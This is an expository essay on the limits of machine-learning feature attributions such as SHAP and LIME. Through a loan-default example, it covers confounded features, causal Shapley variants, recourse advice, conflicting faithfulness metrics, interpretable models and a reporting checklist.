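Utilisation makes no difference to the risk of default once we know whether someone lost their job. But the lender's records have no column for jobs. Of the 320 people in the records with high utilisation, 72 defaulted (22.5 per cent), compared with 48 of the other 680 (7.1 per cent). A model trained on these records correctly estimates both risks. The attribution for high utilisation is about 15 percentage points against a reference with low utilisation. High utilisation would also correctly count as evidence of default under conditional weight of evidence.

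Suppose a charity acts on the attribution and pays off the cards of all 320 people. The same 72 people still default, because the payment doesn't give anyone their job back. (In reality a smaller debt would probably help a little.) The scheme fails even though every number the adviser read was correct.

Adding the missing column corrects the attributions in this example. A model that uses both columns learns risks of 40 per cent with job loss and 5 per cent without it, so utilisation gets zero and job loss gets 35 points, its true effect. But extra columns can also lower the attribution of a real cause. If job loss leads to default only through lost income, and the lender adds a column for current income, an accurate model may need nothing else. Job loss would then get an interventional attribution of zero, although it caused the loss of income that led to default.

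Features can also be effects of what the lender is trying to predict. People who can't keep up with their debts may start calling a debt helpline. A feature recording these calls would predict default very well, but discouraging the calls would not help borrowers repay.

| Relation to default | Example | Does it go along with default? | Would changing it change default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Job loss | Yes | Yes |
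| Proxy for a hidden cause | Utilisation | Yes | No |
| Effect of being unable to repay | Calls to a debt helpline | Yes | No |
| Suppressor | Local price level | No | No |

An accurate model can use all four kinds of feature, and any of them can rank first in a list of attributions. Wilming and colleagues point out that the attribution methods don't distinguish confounded features from suppressors. The model doesn't contain the information needed to tell the four kinds apart. Some of that information is in the data, since a simple tabulation would pick out the price level, but telling a cause from a proxy requires knowledge of how the data arose, or an experiment.

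### How often researchers make the inference

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) looked for this inference in 181 business research papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. People and a language model both classified the papers' claims. Of the papers, 97.8 per cent ranked features by strength and 75.4 per cent interpreted the direction of their effects, which are legitimate claims about a model. But 42.5 per cent also treated the results as findings about the data, for example by reporting which smartphone features customers prefer or what makes hotel guests satisfied.

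The rate of claims of this kind was 16.1 per cent among the 56 papers in leading journals and, by calculation, about 54 per cent among the other 125. Some of those 125 were unpublished manuscripts, so part of the gap may be due to reviewers removing such claims. The rates describe how researchers worded their conclusions, not how many of those conclusions were false.

Wang and colleagues simulated 81 data sets of 5,000 records each, varying the number of features, the correlation between them and the complexity of the true relationship. They searched for the best model for each data set, explained it with feature attributions and compared the attributions with the known truth. They checked whether a feature's attribution moved in the same direction as the true outcome when the feature changed. They also measured how closely the attributions matched the true order of feature importance, using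 a rank correlation that equals 1 for perfect agreement.

On average, SHAP and LIME did well on both, and SHAP did better than LIME. But SHAP's rank correlation fell to about 0.5 on some data sets, and LIME's directions were right only about half of the time on some, about as often as guessing. Correlation between features worsened the results the most. A researcher with one data set can't tell from the attributions whether it is one on which the method does poorly.

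Feature attributions can mislead about the world partly because different models can predict about equally well but rank the features differently. For each data set, Wang and colleagues ranked the features by average SHAP value in ten models whose accuracies were within 3 percentage points of each other. In one data set with 20 features, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. Researchers call this the *Rashomon effect*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

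Wang and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary for attributions to match the truth, but not sufficient. In their simulations, each gain of 5 percentage points in accuracy was associated with a rise of about 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, in how often SHAP got the direction right. But accuracy is a poor guide when the outcome is rare. In the job-loss example, a model that predicts repayment for everybody is right 88 per cent of the time. A model that gives every borrower's exact risk is no more accurate, because even people who lost their jobs are more likely to repay than to default.

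They suggest a more useful check: training several equally accurate models and comparing their attributions. Agreement between the models' SHAP rankings correlated at 0.79 with how well the rankings matched the truth, compared with only 0.09 for agreement between their predictions. The check is less informative about the direction of effects, where the correlation for SHAP was 0.33.

This check can show that the data leave the ranking open, but it can't reveal a confounder. Ten models trained on the 1,000 borrowers without a job column would all give utilisation the same 15 points and mislead the charity. The simulations were an easy test in this respect, because the outcome was calculated from columns that the models could read. Real business data are likely to be harder. Wang and colleagues recommend using attributions to propose hypotheses and more rigorous methods to test them, which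 seems right for the adviser as well.

### Adding causal knowledge to Shapley values

Some researchers have tried to build causal knowledge into the attribution itself. *Causal Shapley values* change the value function to the model's average output if somebody set the known features to the applicant's values in the real world and the effects on other features followed. *Asymmetric Shapley values* change the order in which features enter, so that causes come before their effects.

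Suppose losing a job cuts a borrower's income, and almost nobody in the reference group has lost a job or had a similar fall in income for any other reason. An applicant has lost both a job and income. Model A adds 4 risk points for lost income and doesn't use the job column, while Model B adds 4 points for a lost job and doesn't use the income column. The asymmetric values in the table are computed with the conditional value function.

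| | Model A: job loss, lost income | Model B: job loss, lost income |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0, 4 | 4, 0 |
| Conditional | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Causal | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| Asymmetric | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |

The causal version credits job loss in Model A because losing a job causes the lost income that the model uses. In Model B it gives lost income no credit, because cutting someone's income wouldn't make them lose their job. The conditional version can't make this distinction, since each feature is equally good evidence of the other. The asymmetric version gives all the credit to job loss in both models because it comes first in the causal chain, so an engineer can't use it to find out which column the model uses.

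Asymmetric values handle the suppressor well. Local prices affect incomes, so the price level enters first. Knowing only that the town is expensive leaves the expected output at 0, and adding the second applicant's income lowers it to −1. The price level therefore gets 0 and income gets −1, which correctly describes someone who earns less than is usual in her town. The analyst needed to know only that prices affect incomes and not the other way round.

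According to *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), causal Shapley values require the complete *causal graph* of the features, a diagram with an arrow from each feature to every feature it directly affects. Asymmetric Shapley values can work with part of the graph. A related method, Shapley Flow, gives credit to the arrows instead of the features.

But this knowledge is about how the features affect one another, and the attributions still divide up the model's output, so they don't tell the adviser whether any feature causes default. If the lender's only column is utilisation, the graph has one feature and no arrows, and each version gives utilisation the full 15 points whether or not it causes default.

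Ng and colleagues' own method, Causal SHAP, does bring the outcome into the graph, and it learns the graph from data. An algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables and removes a link whenever a statistical test finds the two independent, given some of the others. It then works out the direction of as many arrows as it can. A second algorithm uses regression to estimate how strongly each variable affects the next, and the method multiplies these strengths along each path to get a feature's total effect on the outcome, $W_i$. It calculates Shapley values with a causal value function and weights each by

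$$\gamma_i = \frac{|W_i|}{\sum_j |W_j|}$$

Finally, it rescales the results so that they add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average.

Ng and colleagues report that the method reduces the scores of features that are merely correlated with the outcome. The weights are meant to do this, giving zero to any feature with no causal path to the outcome. The problem is the rescaling that follows. Suppose a model adds 3 points for one feature and 1 for another that has no effect on default, and the two are independent. The weights leave the 3 unchanged and reduce the 1 to 0, then the rescaling raises the 3 to 4 to preserve the original total. That 4 is neither what the model added for the first feature nor an estimate of the feature's effect on default.

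Rescaling can even reverse the signs. Suppose one feature adds 3 points to the score and the other subtracts 2, so the score is 1 point above the average. Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 turn these contributions into 0.9 and −1.4, which add up to −0.5. Multiplying both by −2 brings the total back to 1 but gives −1.8 and +2.8. The feature that raised the score now seems to have lowered it, and vice versa.

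Learning the graph from data also runs into the adviser's original problem. Algorithms that do this usually assume there are no hidden common causes. Without a job column, nothing in the data accounts for the association between utilisation and default, so the algorithm would keep the link between them.

### What a model can support without causal knowledge

In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) distinguish auditing a model from using it to learn about the world, and argue that current methods mix up the two. In their example, a researcher studies school grades in Portugal. Her simple linear model predicts a mathematics grade of 10.46 for a student with an average grade in Portuguese, and 0.77 more for each extra point in Portuguese. She can read that 0.77 as the strength of an association, with a 95 per cent confidence interval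 from 0.63 to 0.91. A neural network that uses all the available features cuts the average squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights corresponds to anything about students.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the network as a whole can still represent the relationship. They recommend starting with a question about the outcome and the features, such as how mathematics grades vary with Portuguese grades. The researcher then checks whether knowing the probabilities of the outcome given the features would answer it. She then estimates the answer from the model and finite data, and states how uncertain the estimate is. For the grades question, she could average the network's predictions over students with the same Portuguese grade.

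Reading attributions as facts about the world requires no causal graph, but it requires a model that estimates the outcome well and averages taken over realistic records. It yields an association, and Freiesleben and colleagues state that causal conclusions need additional assumptions.

The procedure gives the right answers in both credit examples. The average output among people in towns with a price level of 2 is 0, so the price level has no link with capacity. The average predicted risk is 22.5 per cent among borrowers with high utilisation and 7.1 per cent among the rest, which is true of these borrowers. The adviser gets a separate fact about each feature and, unlike conditional Shapley values, these facts don't have to add up to anyone's score.

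She could have got the 22.5 per cent by counting. A model becomes useful when few borrowers share the same values, or when the question involves several features at once. To find out whether paying down cards prevents default, she needs a trial, or data in which something unrelated to job loss lowered some people's balances.

### Being accepted and becoming able to repay

An applicant who asks how to get a loan may also care about the difference between the model and the world. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) compares how two fields use the word "counterfactual". In causal inference, a researcher chooses a change and estimates how the outcome would differ, usually as an average over a group. Counterfactual explanations rely instead on correlations the model has learned, which may not reflect causes.

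*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes *acceptance*, a change in the model's decision, from *improvement*, a change in the underlying outcome. Its example is a hospital that admits visitors only if a model predicts that they aren't infected with Covid. A visitor with a cough could take cough drops and get in, but she would be just as infectious. Vaccination would lower her actual risk.

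Borrowers have similar options. Suppose someone owes 9,000 on a card with a limit of 10,000. If she opens a second card with a limit of 20,000 and doesn't use it, her utilisation falls from 90 to 30 per cent. Her debt and income are unchanged, so she is no better able to repay, but a lender that looks only at utilisation may now accept her. If she instead moved her debt to a cheaper loan and cut her monthly payments by 150, she would be more likely to keep up with them, but a lender whose data doesn't include monthly payments wouldn't notice.

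König and colleagues propose recommending the cheapest action that makes improvement sufficiently likely:

$$\min_a\ \text{cost}(a, x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(Y' = 1 \mid \mathrm{do}(a), x) \ge \gamma$$

Here $a$ is the action, $x$ the person's present record, $Y'$ the outcome after the action (1 if she repays), and $\gamma$ the required probability. Ordinary counterfactual explanations use the model's decision instead of $Y'$.

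Calculating that probability takes more causal knowledge than any of the attributions above. To calculate it for one person, the analyst needs a full *structural causal model*, a set of equations for how every variable arises from its causes. A version for groups of similar people needs only a causal graph that includes the outcome, provided there are no hidden common causes. König and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge is rarely available in practice.

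Improvement then leads to acceptance if the lender's model estimates the new probabilities correctly. If the average estimate after the action is $\gamma$, and the lender accepts anyone with an estimated probability of repaying above $t$, the chance of acceptance is at least

$$\frac{\gamma - t}{1 - t}$$

This is because the estimates are at most $t$ for people who are still refused and at most 1 for everyone else, so the average can reach $\gamma$ only if enough people are accepted. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $t = 0.5$, the chance of acceptance is at least 90 per cent. But lenders usually set a higher threshold than 0.5. If this lender requires a 90 per cent probability of repayment, the same improvement guarantees only a 50 per cent chance of acceptance.

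König and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated or partly simulated data sets, giving their method the correct causal model. On the three where applicants could game the predictor, methods aimed at acceptance had improvement rates close to zero. In one of these, an employer predicts programming skill from features that include activity on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The acceptance methods advised people to post more updates, while the improvement method advised them to get a degree or more experience. The second kind of advice was harder to follow but far more likely to get them accepted by other models with similar accuracy.

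*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* shows what happens when a lender retrains its model after many people have followed its advice. If applicants inflate a feature that is an effect of the outcome, the feature no longer predicts the outcome well, and the new model gives it less weight. In an example based on real college grades, retraining cut the acceptance rate by nearly 80 per cent among people who had followed advice aimed at getting accepted, but didn't change it for advice aimed at improving the outcome itself.

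Advice to change a cause can also fail. In a constructed example from the same paper, 55 per cent of people with a degree are qualified, and the employer rejects only people who have neither a degree nor any GitHub activity. Everyone with a degree also has GitHub activity, so if the rejected people get degrees, the employer cannot distinguish them from other degree holders. Getting a degree makes only about 18 per cent of them qualified. If they make up a fifth of the new training data, fewer than half of all degree holders are qualified, and the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree.

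Advice on how to improve also does little for someone the model has misjudged. An immigrant with a good salary and no local credit history may already be able to repay, so she doesn't need to improve. Opening a small account to create a record would be a sensible way for her to get accepted. König and colleagues recognise a related case, in which a model rates a person as a Covid risk because of a spurious association with her country of origin. Advice about vaccination would hide why she was refused. She needs an explanation of the model itself so that she can contest the decision.

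## How an attribution can be shown to be wrong

Suppose the lender's software returns 3.5, 1.5 and 1 for the applicant with three marks, instead of 3, 2 and 1. The numbers still add up to 6, so checking the sum doesn't reveal the error. An engineer can find it by running the model on the eight combinations of the applicant's marks and the reference's, which shows that high utilisation adds exactly 3 points in every order of entry. But this proves the numbers wrong only if the supplier has promised Shapley values against a reference without marks. If the supplier has promised only "feature importance", she has nothing to compare the 3.5 with.

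A claim about the refusal needs a different check. "The lender refused her because of her card use" could mean that the lender would have accepted her without the utilisation mark. The lender can test this by clearing the mark on a copy of her application and running the copy through every stage of the process. The copy has 3 points, so it passes at a threshold of 4, which makes the claim true, but fails at a threshold of 3, which makes it false. The sentence could also mean that her card use was enough for a refusal by itself, which is true at a threshold of 3 but false at 4.

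Testing the debt adviser's claim about borrowers requires a trial, such as paying off the cards of a random 160 of the 320 borrowers with high utilisation. If high utilisation caused their extra defaults, about 11 of the 160 would default. But lost jobs were the real cause in that example, so about 36 would default, and the adviser would know that she had misread the attribution.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers to make only claims about explanations that some experiment could refute. Their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners suggests that many users of explanation methods are far from this standard. About 71 per cent had used feature attribution. When asked how they checked that an explanation matched the model, 23.5 per cent said they hadn't checked or had assumed that it did. Not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty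 for 44.1 per cent. The sample is small, and people who like explanations may have been more willing to answer.

The most common check in the survey, which 44.1 per cent used, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge. This can mislead because an expert in lending knows about borrowers, while the attribution may describe the model's calculations. She may reject a correct account of a model that relies on a pattern nobody has noticed, or accept a wrong one because it sounds sensible.

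### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately represents how the model behaves on the input being explained. Most of the many numerical tests of faithfulness change the input and measure how the output changes.

*Infidelity*, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, checks whether the attributions predict what happens to the score when the features change:

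$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\Big(\sum_i I_i\,\phi_i - \big[f(x) - f(x - I)\big]\Big)^2\right]$$

Here $I$ is a list of changes to the features, drawn at random from a distribution that the analyst chooses. The sum is the fall in the score predicted from the attributions, and the square bracket is the actual fall. Lower values are better. The formula treats $\phi_i$ as points per unit of change. In the loan example, this equals the feature's contribution because each mark moves by exactly one unit.

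The other two tests, from DeYoung and colleagues in 2020, apply to a list of selected features $R$, such as the two with the largest attributions. Here $x^{(E)}$ is the record with the features in $E$ reset to their reference values, and $N$ is the set of all features.

$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R) = f(x) - f\big(x^{(N \setminus R)}\big) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{COMP}(R) = f(x) - f\big(x^{(R)}\big)$$

*Sufficiency* measures how far the model's score falls when the listed features are kept and the rest are reset. The drop is small if the listed features are enough to produce the score, so lower is better. *Comprehensiveness* measures the drop when only the listed features are reset. It is large if the model relied on them, so higher is better. DeYoung and colleagues designed both measures for text, where the tests delete words instead of resetting columns.

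When one mark is reset at a time, the applicant's attributions of 3, 2 and 1 have an infidelity of 0. The list of utilisation and history has a sufficiency of 6 − 5 = 1 and a comprehensiveness of 6 − 1 = 5, and no other pair does better on either measure. The tests agree because the model is a plain sum, so the listed features add the same number of points when kept as the score loses when they are removed.

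The agreement ends once features interact. If the lender adds 2 extra points for high utilisation combined with recent inquiries, the applicant scores 8 and her Shapley values are 4, 2 and 2. Clearing one mark at a time lowers the score by 5 for utilisation, 2 for history and 3 for inquiries. The infidelity of the Shapley values is therefore (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67, even though they are computed exactly. The list 5, 2, 3 has an infidelity of 0, but it adds up to 10, which is 2 more than the score. If the test instead clears all three marks at once, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0 and the list 5, 2, 3 has an infidelity of 4. Any other list that adds up to 8, including 8, 0 and 0, also gets 0. An infidelity figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the distribution of changes used to compute it.

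### One model with three different winners

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these tests can put the same two explanations in opposite order. They do it with a single model of four yes-or-no features, here called A to D, all present in the case and absent in the reference. These are the scores that the proof needs:

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 20 |
| B, C, D | 8 |
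| A, C, D | 17 |
| A, B, D | 18 |
| A, B, C | 19 |
| A, B | 1 |
| B, C | 7 |
| C, D | 6 |
| A, D | 5 |

Removing A alone causes a drop of 12 points, and removing B, C or D alone causes a drop of 3, 2 or 1. The proof compares three attributions. Infidelity uses all four drops, with one feature removed at a time, while the other two tests use only the two features with the highest values.

| Attribution to A, B, C, D | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
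|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A, B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B, C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C, D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does best on one test. The one that perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature does worst on the other two. It ranks A and B highest, but the model scores only 1 point with A and B alone, so the attribution does poorly on sufficiency. The model still scores 6 points with only C and D, so the attribution also does poorly on comprehensiveness. The model isn't erratic, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

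The proof shows that such conflicts can occur, but not how often. Sarpong and Commey report a study by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular tests correlated only weakly with one another, and the method that came first on one test often came last on another. A developer who can choose the test can therefore choose one on which a favoured method scores well.

### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

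Shanklin and colleagues explain the conflict by writing every test in one form:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e; x) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big]$$

where $e$ is the explanation. The *comparisons*, drawn from $\nu$, are the altered records on which the analyst runs the model. The *assessment* $\ell$ defines which response counts in the explanation's favour. The *aggregation* $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging them.

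| Test | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Records with random changes | The attributions predict the change in score, with a penalty for the squared error | Average |
| Sufficiency | The record with only the listed features kept | The score stays high | Only one comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | The record with the listed features reset | The score falls | Only one comparison |

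They rewrite eight published tests in this way without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Some tests check whether the numbers match the changes in score, some whether the score depends on the chosen features, and some whether those features are enough to support it.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that each of the eight tests defines a different quantity and measures it exactly, so the tests can't be ranked by how accurately they measure a single quantity. They take "faithful" to mean that an explanation's claim about the model is accurate, but a list such as "utilisation, history" doesn't state a definite claim. It may mean that the score depends on these features or that they are enough to produce it. Which meaning applies has to depend on the explanation's purpose, and in their case study of refusal notices the law settled only part of the question.

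This is persuasive for the tests they chose, but the conclusion depends partly on that choice. Their form admits only tests that judge a fixed model by its scores on altered inputs, so the tests unsurprisingly share a standard. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must trace the model's internal calculation has a different standard, and a test of it wouldn't fit the form.

Tests that retrain the model are also poorly suited to checking an attribution. In ROAR ("remove and retrain"), Sara Hooker and colleagues delete the features that an attribution ranks highest, train a new model on what remains, and measure how much accuracy drops. This avoids testing a model on records unlike those it was trained on, but it tests a different model from the one the attribution describes. If a credit file has two columns for the same late payment, deleting one doesn't reduce the new model's accuracy,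 even if the original model relied entirely on that column.

Létoffé and colleagues in effect apply a stricter version of the sufficiency test. The usual test fills in the other features in one way, while theirs requires the listed features to guarantee the output whatever values the others take. SHAP fails the stricter test in their counterexamples because it gives 0 to the only feature that guarantees the output, even though its values add up correctly.

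### What an attribution claims

Haufe and colleagues think that the trouble starts earlier, when researchers invent a method before they have defined a problem for it to solve. They give LIME as an example. Its paper doesn't define which features a correct explanation would highlight, so LIME's output becomes the definition of importance and can't be wrong. They recommend working in the opposite order:

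1. Find out what the people who will use the explanation need to know.
2. Turn that need into a formal problem.
3. Design a method for the problem.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the method solves it.
5. Test the method on data for which the right answer is known.
6. Only then improve other qualities, such as stability.

A counterfactual explanation already fits this pattern. The problem is to find a smallest set of changes that reverses a decision, and anyone who can run the lender's process can check the answer. The adviser needs a method that solves a different problem, and that method could fail by giving weight to a feature with no link to default. Testing for this mistake requires data produced by a known process, because the usual removal tests can't detect it. In the earlier example of income and local prices, resetting the price level changes the model's output, so the weight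 on prices passes a removal test even though prices have nothing to do with the ability to repay.

An obvious objection is that methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because predictions became measurably better, while explanation research has no such signal. With the help of a language model, they examined 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77 per cent proposed a new method, and 11 per cent contained a formal definition of what the explanation was for. (The language model agreed with the researchers on 88 per cent of a sample of 25 answers, so the figures are approximate.)

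A formal definition doesn't fully solve the problem, though. Shapley values were formally defined before anyone applied them to models, and people still misread them. Haufe and colleagues also concede that nobody can formally prove that a definition captures what users wanted.

The title of *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) suggests another approach, which treats an explanation as a statistic that answers a stated question. The mean and the median of a town's incomes differ, and which one is appropriate depends on what the summary is for. In the same way, 4 and 5 are both correct numbers for utilisation in the lender's rule with extra points. The 4 is its average step over all orders of entry, and the 5 is what the applicant would save by clearing it alone. It would be wrong to give her the 4 if she asked about clearing it. This approach suits an analyst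 who knows the questions, but an applicant who receives only a list of numbers can't tell which question each one answers.

According to Shanklin and colleagues, Jacovi and Goldberg consider the usual demand for faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and also require an explanation to be faithful to the causal chain that people attribute to it. Suppose the letter says "high utilisation", and the applicant infers that paying off her cards would have got her the loan. At a threshold of 3 her inference is false, so the letter fails this requirement even if the attribution behind it is accurate.

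Testing what readers infer from an attribution catches errors that the numerical tests miss, because none of those tests involves a reader. It also makes faithfulness depend on who is reading, since an engineer and an applicant may draw different inferences from the same list. A lender can't be responsible for every misunderstanding, but it can ask some applicants what they infer and add a sentence to correct the usual inference where it is wrong.

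### Using a model that people can read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed a more radical solution. She argued that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining black boxes (models too complicated or too secret to follow) and instead use interpretable models, whose rules a person can read, like the lender's 3, 2 and 1. The main attraction of interpretable models is that they need no separate explanation, which could be wrong. An explanation that matched a black box on every input would be a copy of it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and users seldom know where.

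Few methods would answer the engineer's question better than reading the lender's formula. She can see what it does with a utilisation mark without a value function, a reference or a faithfulness test. But the formula has to be short enough to follow. The score for child abuse reports that confused social workers came from a linear model with more than 400 features. Moshkovitz and colleagues accordingly define interpretable models as those with explicit rules and a complexity on a human scale.

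A readable model only partly answers the applicant's question, because it doesn't contain the threshold, the identity check or the employee who looked at the file. It doesn't answer the adviser's question at all. A model with one rule, "22.5 per cent risk with high utilisation, 7.1 per cent without", is as readable as a model can be, but a reader can't learn from it that the real cause is job loss. Haufe and colleagues make the same objection with suppressors, since a reader can easily mistake the minus sign in front of the local price level for a fact about expensive towns.

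Rudin's side can fairly reply that she is comparing two kinds of model, and that a black box has the limits just described as well as its own. A readable model can even help with the rest of the process. For example, the lender refused the woman because her passport and credit file had different surnames. If it publishes its points and its threshold of 4, she can work out that she scored 3 and that something other than her score must have caused the refusal. Haufe and colleagues also grant that a model with few features leaves fewer to investigate.

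The harder limit is that an interpretable model isn't always available. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer interpretable models "when feasible", but note that many modern models, including large language models, have no known interpretable form. A lender whose data has a few dozen meaningful columns can try an interpretable model and measure how much accuracy it loses, if any. But if the lender relies on a score bought from an agency, simplifying its own model won't make the agency's model interpretable.

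### A reporting checklist

Where a lender or researcher does use attributions, a modest safeguard is to state what the numbers are. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for this. They offer it as a proposal, and no standards body has adopted it. For the applicant with 6 points, it could look like this:

| Item | Entry for the applicant |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | The lender's points formula; the output is the score, in risk points |
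| 2. Features and display | Three yes-or-no marks, one column each; signed numbers, not rescaled |
| 3. Reference | One record with no marks, which scores 0 |
| 4. Value function | Left-out marks take the reference's value |
| 5. Orders or sampling | All six orders of entry |
| 6. Axioms | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity hold |
| 7. Approximation | None; eight model runs |
| 8. Sanity check | With points of 1, 1 and 4 in the formula, the attributions become 1, 1 and 4 |
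| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0 when one mark changes at a time; clearing one mark leaves the others' numbers unchanged |
| 10. Known failure modes | Another reference would give other numbers; the points are not effects on default |

The first four entries would keep a reader from comparing this list with one of 1.8, 1.4 and 0.8 and concluding that one of them must be wrong, since the second list compares the applicant with all applicants. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the typical rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They advise checking that both explanations cover the same output and the same features, then comparing value functions and references, then measuring the sampling error. A difference is a real disagreement only if it remains after these steps.

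The checklist requires people to disclose their choices, but not to justify them. A lender could compare the applicant only with people who share the most embarrassing mark on her record, report that reference honestly, and complete the checklist while still producing a misleading list of attributions. Sarpong and Commey's example of a completed checklist, for a credit-risk model with 14 columns, reports an infidelity of 0.012 under small random noise. This tests tiny changes to a record, while the attributions compare the borrower with a sample of 1,000 training records, so the figure is weak evidence of their accuracy.

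None of the ten items covers how the score became a decision. The lender could fill in every line correctly for the woman with two surnames and still send her a list with card use at the top. Two more lines would have prevented this, one for the stage at which the application ended and one for the rule or threshold that applied there.
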